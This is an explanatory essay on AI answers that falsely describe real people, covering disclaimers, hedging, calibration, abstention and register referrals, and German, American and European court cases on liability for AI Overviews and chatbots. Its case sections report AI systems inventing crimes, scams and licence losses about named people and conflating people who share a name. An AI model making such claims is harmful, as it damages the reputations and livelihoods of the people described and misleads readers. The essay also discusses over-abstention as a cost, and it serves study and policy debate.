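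Readers also need enough knowledge to recognise a mismatch. Most people can see that a page about Alberta doesn't support a claim about Scotland. It is harder to notice that a page is about a different doctor with the same name, or that a study of children doesn't support a dose for adults. Highlighting a passage can make these mismatches even harder to spot, because the doctor's specialty or the patients' ages may appear only at the top of the page.

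Developers could make some of these problems more visible. When the software finds no page that supports a statement, it could display a note to that effect instead of linking to the nearest match. For a credential, it could link to the official register, which is authoritative even when it doesn't match the answer.

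## Do warnings, confidence labels and declining to answer reduce the harm?

Even without a good link, a company can warn readers, have the system express doubt, or have it decline to answer. Companies already show disclaimers, decline some questions and withhold some AI Overviews. But nearly all the experiments on how readers respond took place in laboratories or online surveys, often with models that are now old. In those experiments, warnings that pointed to a particular doubtful answer worked better than general warnings, which had little effect.

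### Disclaimers

In 2025 the line below ChatGPT's text box read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Google's overviews included the warning "AI responses may include mistakes" and, on many health questions, advice to consult a professional. Such warnings are the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so they don't help readers decide which answers to check.

A disclaimer prevents harm only if the reader notices it, doubts the answer, checks it and finds the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI systems that can make mistakes. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured whether people doubted it. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students who saw a "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice took its diagnostic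 advice about as often as students who saw no notice. In another, a warning focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the false statements they read.

Making the warning bigger may not help. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice with no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. People rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 3.12 to 3.40, and placement had no statistically significant effect. However, the 3.12 was for paragraphs with no disclaimer, so the ratings are poor evidence of how much disclaimers influence people.

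One respondent said the disclaimer increased their confidence in the information because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. If many readers react this way, disclaimers could make false answers more convincing. But this was a single remark in a small study, so we can't infer how common the reaction is.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A system can also express doubt in the answer itself. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim et al., 2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to look up. Most participants also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot wrote in 2023, chosen so that half were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but it seems".

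| What people saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Saying "I'm not sure" undid most of the harm from a very unreliable AI. The effects of the impersonal version were smaller and not statistically significant.

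The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. People who saw "I'm not sure" did about equally well on hedged and unhedged answers (75.7% and 73.6% correct). The phrase seems to have made them warier of all the system's answers, which helped because the system was wrong half the time. If a system were right nine times out of ten, random hedges would cast doubt on nine right answers for every wrong one.

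People who saw "I'm not sure" were also less willing to use the system, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. A company whose system admits uncertainty could therefore lose users to competitors whose systems don't.

Small changes in wording may also matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would accept a trivia answer rather than look it up themselves. People relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% and "I'm sure it's" 88%. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance. But people clearly treated "I'm not sure" almost as a refusal, so developers can't easily use it for an answer that is probably right.

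### Calibration

A hedge is most useful when it appears on answers that are more likely to be wrong. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) defines miscalibration as a systematic mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. In a well-calibrated system, for example, about 90% of the answers labelled "90% sure" are right.

Suppose a system labels 60 answers "90% sure" and 40 answers "60% sure". If it is well calibrated, 54 of the first group and 24 of the second will be right. Suppose instead that only 42 and 22 are right, which is 70% and 55%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps and gives more weight to labels that cover more answers:

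0.6 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.55| = 0.14

The labels are therefore off by 14 percentage points on average.

Confidence labels can help readers decide which answers to check only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A system that is right 78% of the time could label every answer "78% sure" and have no calibration error, even though its right and wrong answers would all have the same label.

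In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. They calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, or to "true" when asked if its answer was true. Readers normally don't see these probabilities. When one answer was right and another was wrong, models had higher confidence in the right one 75% to 78% of the time, while readers did only about 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

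The researchers then had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. But the readers' own answers did not improve. Most had no specialist knowledge, so they could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know the correct one.

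People searching the web can look elsewhere, so labels may help them more. In the second SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, when the tool was wrong, people who saw coloured highlighting on low-confidence figures did considerably better than people who did not. Li and Aral found that coloured highlighting lowered trust, but they did not measure whether people caught errors.

Confidence labels are less useful when the source is wrong. Suppose a system retrieves the conference programme that misprints Dr Marsh's medical school as Bristol. The model will likely give "Bristol" a high probability because the page contains it. A label based on that probability would make the false answer look more reliable.

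### Telling the model to be careful

Developers can also add a caution to the instructions that the model receives with each question. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, using 300 made-up patient cases. Each case contained one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* quotes one of the fake terms, "renal stormblood rebound echo".

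On average, the six models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of cases. Adding a caution, which Medical Economics (2025) describes as one line long, reduced this to 44%, preventing about a third of the errors. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, it reduced the rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next token, did not significantly reduce errors.

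A follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-5 accepted the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o had, but in only 7.67% when a caution was added. GPT-5 could evidently avoid most of these errors, but it usually needed the caution to do so.

These rates measure the benefit of the caution, but not how often it would make a model doubt a real but rare disease. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to abstain when evidence was lacking eliminated fabrications, but the models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

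Few people will add a caution to an ordinary search, so a caution mainly helps if the company that runs the search tool adds it for them. Readers usually can't see whether the company has done this.

### Declining to answer

Declining to answer prevents false answers by reducing coverage, the share of questions a system answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, that each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. Llama declined about 31% of the questions and fabricated answers to 30%, while Gemma declined fewer than 3% and fabricated answers to almost 59%.

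A model that declines more questions usually gives fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. When Gemini 3 Pro declined SimpleQA questions on which its two answers disagreed, it avoided about two wrong answers for each right one it gave up. That is worthwhile for someone choosing a surgeon but perhaps not for someone doing a crossword.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and business. Models can't search during the test and are told that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining neither gains nor loses points. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

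By December 2026 the best models were doing much better, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The table gives the published accuracy for four models, and the other columns are calculated from their scores or error rates.

| Model | Results from | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
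| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

The 2026 version left out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably larger than it looks. Even so, when Claude Fable 5.2 didn't give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time (12 of 21).

Google's Gemini 4 Argon was far more cautious. It gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, so no more than 4% of all its responses were wrong. But since its overall score was no higher than Claude Fable 5.2's 67, it must have declined or only partly answered at least 30% of the questions. A model can also have a low error rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, gave wrong answers to only 8% of the questions it didn't get right.

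Newer models don't always decline to answer more often. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The newer model's net score was slightly lower.

Training a model to decline only the questions it should is hard. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models often fail to abstain on questions that have no answer, and *PhantomBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which training for helpfulness made models less willing to decline. Rewarding models for declining can also make them decline too often, which *KARL* (2026) describes as an "abstention trap" that can occur early in training. Its method, which accounts for what the model knows, cut fabrications by 38.6% in Llama 3.1 and improved accuracy by 4.0%.

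*PhantomBench* also found that a model's behaviour on concepts that don't exist is a good guide to its behaviour on rare real ones. Developers could therefore use invented subjects to test whether a model is likely to guess about obscure real ones. The test might also work for little-known people, although they are not quite the same as rare concepts.

### Withholding the AI answer

A search engine can also show its ordinary links without an AI answer. After an AI overview suggested adding glue to pizza in 2024, Google said it aimed not to show overviews for hard news and had tightened its rules for health searches. In January 2026 it removed overviews from some searches about liver tests after the Guardian reported that the overviews were misleading, but some differently worded searches still produced them.

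Google showed AI overviews for nearly all the questions in both the health audit and NPR's test of foreign propaganda, so it has not withheld them from health searches in general or from contested news stories.

Withholding overviews on a whole topic removes good answers along with bad ones. But readers still get the links, so they lose less than when a chatbot declines and offers nothing else. Agarwal and Sen's experiment is the closest thing to a live test of this measure, but they did not test whether people without overviews ended up with more accurate beliefs.

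### Making readers pause, and training them

Some designs make people think before they accept an AI answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three in a 2021 experiment, which Blanchard and colleagues include in their review. Participants chose ingredients to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose for themselves first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw each suggestion immediately with an explanation. But people disliked the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

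These methods would need changing for search. Asking a patient to guess where Dr Marsh trained before showing the answer would achieve little, because the patient has no idea. A pause might work better if it prompted the patient to open a source. But it would also delay everyone about to read a correct answer, so companies would probably be reluctant to add one.

Training can backfire if it teaches people to use AI without teaching them when it fails. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84% of those without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those who had GPT-4 and about 60% of those who also had training in how to use it.

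More specific information seems to help. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who learned where an AI system tended to fail became better at catching its errors in all three kinds of task tested. For a patient searching for a doctor, the equivalent might be a note that AI answers often mix up people who share a name. The patient would then have something definite to check, such as the doctor's specialty.

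### Can warnings do harm?

One objection to putting a warning on every answer is that people learn to ignore it. If 9% of answers are wrong, someone who checks 100 of them will find nothing wrong with 91. If the system instead labels only 20 of those 100 answers as doubtful, and these include six of the nine errors, 30% of the labelled answers will be wrong, so the label is worth taking seriously.

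The other three errors are now among 80 answers without a label, and readers may assume that those answers are safe to trust. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. There is less direct evidence that people tire of AI disclaimers. Testing this would require following the same readers for weeks or months, which none of the experiments described here did.

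Warnings can also make people reject correct answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more did better when its first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. A warning that lowers trust in every answer would therefore help when the answer is wrong and hurt when it is right. Bo and colleagues tested measures including a disclaimer and highlighting on logic puzzles and estimation tasks. The measures made people rely less on wrong advice but generally did not make them better at judging when to rely on advice.

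The harm from doubting a correct answer depends on what the reader does next. Someone who doubts an answer about a surgeon's licence and checks the official register loses a minute or two, but someone who doubts advice to go to hospital and stays at home could be seriously harmed. Warnings are therefore safer when they include a way to check the answer.

### Sending credential questions to the register

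*KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which a system that declines to answer also explains how to find reliable information. This suits questions about credentials because developers can often identify the right source in advance. When someone asks whether a British doctor has a licence, the software could link to the General Medical Council's register instead of writing an answer.

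Similarly, when people asked ChatGPT how to vote in the 2024 American election, it referred them to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. OpenAI counted about a million such responses in the month before the election. Referrals are therefore practical on a large scale, but OpenAI did not report how many people followed them.

A referral can fail too. The software might send the reader to the wrong country's register, where a genuine doctor appears unlicensed. And a reader who wants a quick answer can ask another chatbot instead.

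Suppose 1,000 patients ask an AI system where their surgeons trained, and it would answer 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly. If it gives only a link to the register, and 300 patients follow it and find the right answer, nobody gets a wrong answer, but 600 fewer patients get a right one. If it gives both an answer and a link, 900 patients still get the right answer, but most of the other 100 will probably believe the wrong one, because few people open links beside an AI answer. Many patients might reasonably prefer to have an answer when they want the name of a medical school. For a current licence or a suspension, the link alone is better, because a mistake could seriously harm the patient or the doctor.

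## Who is legally responsible for a false answer that the user could have checked?

Few laws require a company to send credential questions to an official register. If it writes an answer instead and the answer is false, a court may have to decide who is responsible. Companies often argue that they warned users and gave them links, so users could have checked the answer. But the person who sues is often not the user. For example, Dr Helen Marsh would lose work if an AI Overview falsely stated that she had lost her licence and her patients believed it without checking.

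The argument that the user could have checked is simplest when the user is the one suing. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could claim the reduction after his trip, but linked to a page that said he couldn't. Air Canada argued that he could have read that page. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, because it saw no reason for customers to trust one part of a company's website less than another, and awarded him about C$650 in damages. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own rules, whereas a search engine mostly describes other people, using other people's pages. Courts disagree about whether the result is the search engine's own statement.

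### The Munich ruling

In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a German publishing house and the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), which Google itself suggests when people type the publisher's name. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, and gave advice on what to do. A version six days later added that the publisher billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that had never taken place.

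The overview seems to have confused the publisher with other companies. Its first cited source, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher, and none of the linked pages connected the publisher with those companies.

On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and a related company (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is a preliminary injunction, a fast ruling that protects someone before any full trial. It awarded no compensation, and the publishers did not have to show that anyone at Google had been careless.

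SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that in Germany, search engines are usually liable for other people's content only if they know of a violation and fail to act. Google wanted the same rule applied to its AI overviews, but the court held that they were Google's own statements. The overview had answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

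The court also reasoned that search engines get lenient treatment because people could hardly use the internet without links to pages, and because a search engine can't investigate every page it lists. It found that neither reason applied to overviews, since people can find pages without them and Google can compare an overview with its sources. If Google were not liable, the publishers might also have had nobody to sue, because the law firm had written about somebody else.

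Google argued that the links showed users the sources of the information. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check an overview against those links. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that people are normally liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. It compared overviews to newspaper front pages. A German newspaper can be liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The court also noted that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

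The trade news site PPC Land correctly describes this as a ruling that an "AI-generated" label is not enough, but the court also found that the overview contained no sign that it might be unreliable. The court did not decide whether a prominent warning beside a doubtful sentence would have changed the result. The comparison with front pages suggests that a small, general disclaimer would not have changed it.

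Before the publishers sued, their lawyers complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. They filled it in, but on 10 February the overview still made similar claims. The court thought a duty to check an overview might arise only after a complaint, but it didn't have to settle the point because Google had received one. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this refusal may matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is. They would have to investigate complaints that are not obviously justified.

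Google submitted customer reviews to the court that complained about the publisher's service, and some of the overview's claims may have come from them. The court held that anonymous reviews did not show the claims were true, and that Google had made the claims its own by rewording them. On this reasoning, Google could be responsible for falsehoods it repeated from a source, as well as for fabrications and conflations. An example is the misprint that gave Marsh's medical school as Bristol, if it damaged her reputation.

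By the time of the hearing, new overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that had been the subject of similar claims. The court still granted the injunction because the software generates each overview from scratch and might repeat the old claims.

### The Berlin ruling

Four days later, on 1 June, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, took a different view of the same features. A cosmetics company objected that AI Overviews and AI Mode named its perfumes alongside cheap imitations and linked to the sellers. The court rejected the claim, holding that a reasonably attentive user would recognise an AI Overview as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to write content of its own. It found that the links, the extracts and the ordinary results underneath made this clear, so Google did not need to distance itself from the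 text.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* notes that the AI in the Berlin case apparently summarised other websites fairly accurately. The main question was a trademark one, whether Google had used the perfume brands in its own commercial communication. A court could find that Google was not advertising imitation perfumes and still hold it responsible for falsely calling a publisher a fraud.

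The courts disagreed about how much control Google has over its answers. The Berlin court held that the content of an answer depends on which web pages fit the query, and that Google does not steer it. This describes an accurate summary reasonably well, but it doesn't explain a fabrication, which by definition comes from no page. Google also chooses the model and the instructions it receives.

The Munich and Berlin courts also described users differently, and both relied on the page's design and earlier cases rather than on studies of users. The evidence that people seldom open the links supports the Munich court's concern. It doesn't quite refute the Berlin court, because people may know that an overview summarises other websites and still not check it.

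### Other German cases and the appeals

Three further German decisions address the same problem under different laws. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court considered a complaint from doctors about an AI Overview on a medical procedure. It accepted that Google could in principle be liable under competition law but rejected the claim because it found the overview was not false when read as a whole. Later that month a Hamburg court issued an injunction over a false statement by xAI's chatbot Grok about how the campaign group Campact is funded. In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm based a similar duty on the law of unfair competition. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees these decisions and the Munich ruling as converging. They may converge on false statements, but he does not discuss the Berlin ruling.

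None of this is settled. The Munich ruling was not final in June, and Google said it would appeal, according to DW's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. In Germany, preliminary injunction cases cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, so it cannot rule in the Munich or Berlin injunction cases. It could rule in the Hamm case, because the judges there allowed an appeal.

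### What someone must prove in the United States

American defamation law gives companies more room to argue that they warned the reader. The person suing generally has to prove publication, fault and damages, as well as a false and damaging statement. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge's opinion in one of the first such cases against Google, explains how these requirements might apply to AI.

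Publication means that the statement reached at least one person other than its subject. If Marsh looks herself up and nobody else sees the false answer, it does not count as published. Because AI answers change from one search to the next, she may find it hard to show what anyone else saw.

The fault she must prove depends on whether she is a public figure. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, meaning that the company did not take reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The proof must concern the particular people responsible for the statement, such as a reporter or an editor at a newspaper. Showing that the company in general had reason to know is not enough. The user may be the first person to read an AI answer, so it matters a great deal whether somebody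 complained and who at the company read the complaint.

Rules on damages vary by state. Some states presume harm from certain accusations, such as those of serious crimes. Tennessee requires proof of harm, but emotional distress or humiliation can be enough, even if the person lost no money.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

OpenAI won the best-known American case partly because the reader was sceptical. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. According to the summary, the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group, but the suit had nothing to do with him. Riehl had a copy of the complaint, established within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and never published it.

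A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. As Google described the ruling to the Delaware court, the Georgia judge asked whether a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could have been misled, and whether Riehl had been. Both points counted against Walters because ChatGPT had shown warnings that it could be wrong and Riehl had not believed the answer.

The case also failed on fault and damages. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up. The court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. Walters had also suffered no financial loss.

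Most readers, unlike Riehl, are not journalists with the relevant document in front of them. The case is good authority that a company may escape liability when the only known reader recognised the error, but weaker authority when patients believed an overview and chose another doctor. Those patients would be better witnesses for Marsh, but they are less likely to find out that they were misled.

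### Three later suits against Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025. He lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI made about him between August and October that year, including that he had sexually assaulted women, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. She did not decide whether Google had defamed him, because at this stage a Delaware judge has to assume his factual claims are true and consider only whether he could conceivably win. Google did not argue that the statements were true.

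Google cited *Walters* to argue that its own warnings made it unreasonable to rely on the answers and ruled out actual malice. Adams left these questions for later because she had no evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were or who saw them. But she rejected part of the comparison with *Walters*, because in Delaware a reader need not have believed the statement. Scepticism like Riehl's would therefore not necessarily defeat the claim.

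Starbuck also says he complained to Google on social media in 2023 and 2024 and in letters to its legal department in July and August 2025, all before any of the 22 statements. If he can prove that the letters identified these falsehoods and reached people who could have corrected them, his evidence of fault will be much stronger than Walters's was.

Other parts of Starbuck's case look weaker. He relies on the chatbot's "admissions" that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered it to harm people like him. Google objected that he wants the court to disbelieve its AI's statements about him but believe these. Adams called the engineering theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. A model can also make up admissions, so Google's records should be far better evidence. Claims Journal's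 *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) adds that Starbuck dropped an earlier, similar suit against Meta.

James Keene's case also involves accusations of serious crime. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. He alleges that in May 2025 Google stated he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia", and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. He says the Wikipedia article said no such thing. If he is right, anyone who opened the article could have discovered the error.

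In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case go ahead. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October and that Google had not yet responded the next day. The complaint alleges that the false statements continued until at least late September. One overview Keene cites placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. Larry Hall, the convicted kidnapper from whom Keene tried to obtain a confession, has been serving a life sentence there, so the AI may have confused the two men. No court has yet found that Google defamed Keene.

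Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. It alleges that Google's AI described a nonexistent lawsuit by the state's attorney general, and that customers cancelled contracts after reading about it. Its claim fits American law better than Starbuck's because the company can try to identify specific lost sales. It also would not have to prove actual malice if the court treats it as a private business rather than a public figure.

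### Does the American immunity cover AI answers?

Section 230, a law from 1996, may protect Google even if an answer is defamatory. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so people generally can't sue Google over a defamatory page in its ordinary results. But a service that is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a provider of that information and loses the protection.

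Fabrications are the hardest errors to bring under the immunity. If an AI answer invents a disciplinary record for Marsh, no other person provided that information. A false accusation copied word for word from a newspaper is easier to cover because the newspaper provided it. Conflation falls between the two, since other people provided each fact but the system joined them into a false account. It is also uncertain whether the immunity covers paraphrases, because ordinary search engines have always shortened and rearranged what they display.

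In a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect content that an AI system generates itself, but his remark was not a ruling. Google did not raise the immunity in its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case, so Adams had no reason to decide the question.

If courts protect companies from liability only for copied text, companies will have a reason to quote their sources instead of rewriting them. This could help readers, who catch more errors when they see the original passage. But Marsh would then have no claim against Google over a copied falsehood, and would have to find and sue whoever wrote it.

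### Accuracy and transparency in Europe

European data protection law might help the person a false answer is about, even if nobody else has read it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in Norway as well as the EU, requires personal data to be accurate. Companies must take every reasonable step to correct or delete inaccurate data without delay.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. It argued that OpenAI could not avoid the duty of accuracy by telling users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

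That argument is persuasive, because the GDPR's duty is to the person the data describe, and a warning to somebody else doesn't help Holmen. But it is less clear what a correction would involve, since a language model has no entry for Holmen that an engineer could edit. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped calling him a murderer, but noyb was concerned that the false information might remain in the model. A company can block a particular answer without knowing whether the model would still produce it in response to a different question.

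The GDPR does not protect companies, which is why the Munich publishers could not use it. A doctor or a job applicant could.

Transparency rules help a person in Holmen's position much less. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. A company could meet both requirements and still give a false answer about Marsh. Neither requires it to check the answer, link it to a good source or compensate her. The Munich court noted that the Act lets people complain to a regulator but doesn't change their other legal rights.

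The EU also has a non-binding code of practice on transparency for AI-generated content. Grünecker argues that the code supports the Berlin court's approach, because it focuses on managing risks and does not treat everything companies' models write as the companies' own statements. The code does have that emphasis, but it is about labelling content and was not meant to settle who is liable when the content is false.

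### The case for and against provider liability

The best argument for making providers responsible is that they can prevent the harm with less effort than readers can. Suppose 10,000 people read a false statement about Marsh. If each spent two minutes checking it, they would spend about 333 hours in total. Google could use software to compare the statement with its sources before anyone saw it, and could investigate if Marsh complained. If the law relied on readers to check, Marsh would depend on strangers who have little reason to protect her and no duty to do so.

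The best argument against liability is that it could remove useful answers as well as false ones. Suppose an AI system correctly tells patients about 1,000 suspended doctors and falsely reports that ten others are suspended. If each false report costs the company $50,000, it owes $500,000. The company earns very little from the 1,000 correct warnings, though they may be very valuable to patients, so it may stop answering such questions. Dishonest people could make this worse by threatening to sue over true answers.

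Google's lawyers said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but they offered no evidence, and the Munich court was not convinced.

The case for liability is strongest when someone has complained and wants the company to stop repeating a falsehood. Investigating takes resources, but the company can compare the answer with its sources, and a general warning to readers doesn't correct the falsehood. The case is weakest when someone seeks large damages for an error that the company had taken reasonable care to avoid and had not heard about. A clear warning that readers actually saw matters more in that situation, because it may show that the company took some care or that fewer people believed the answer.

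A rule that depends on complaints would still leave out people who never learn what an AI system has written about them. Marsh can search for her own name, but she can't see the answers her patients received last month. Only the company could show her those answers, if it kept records of them, and it would have to protect the privacy of the patients who asked.
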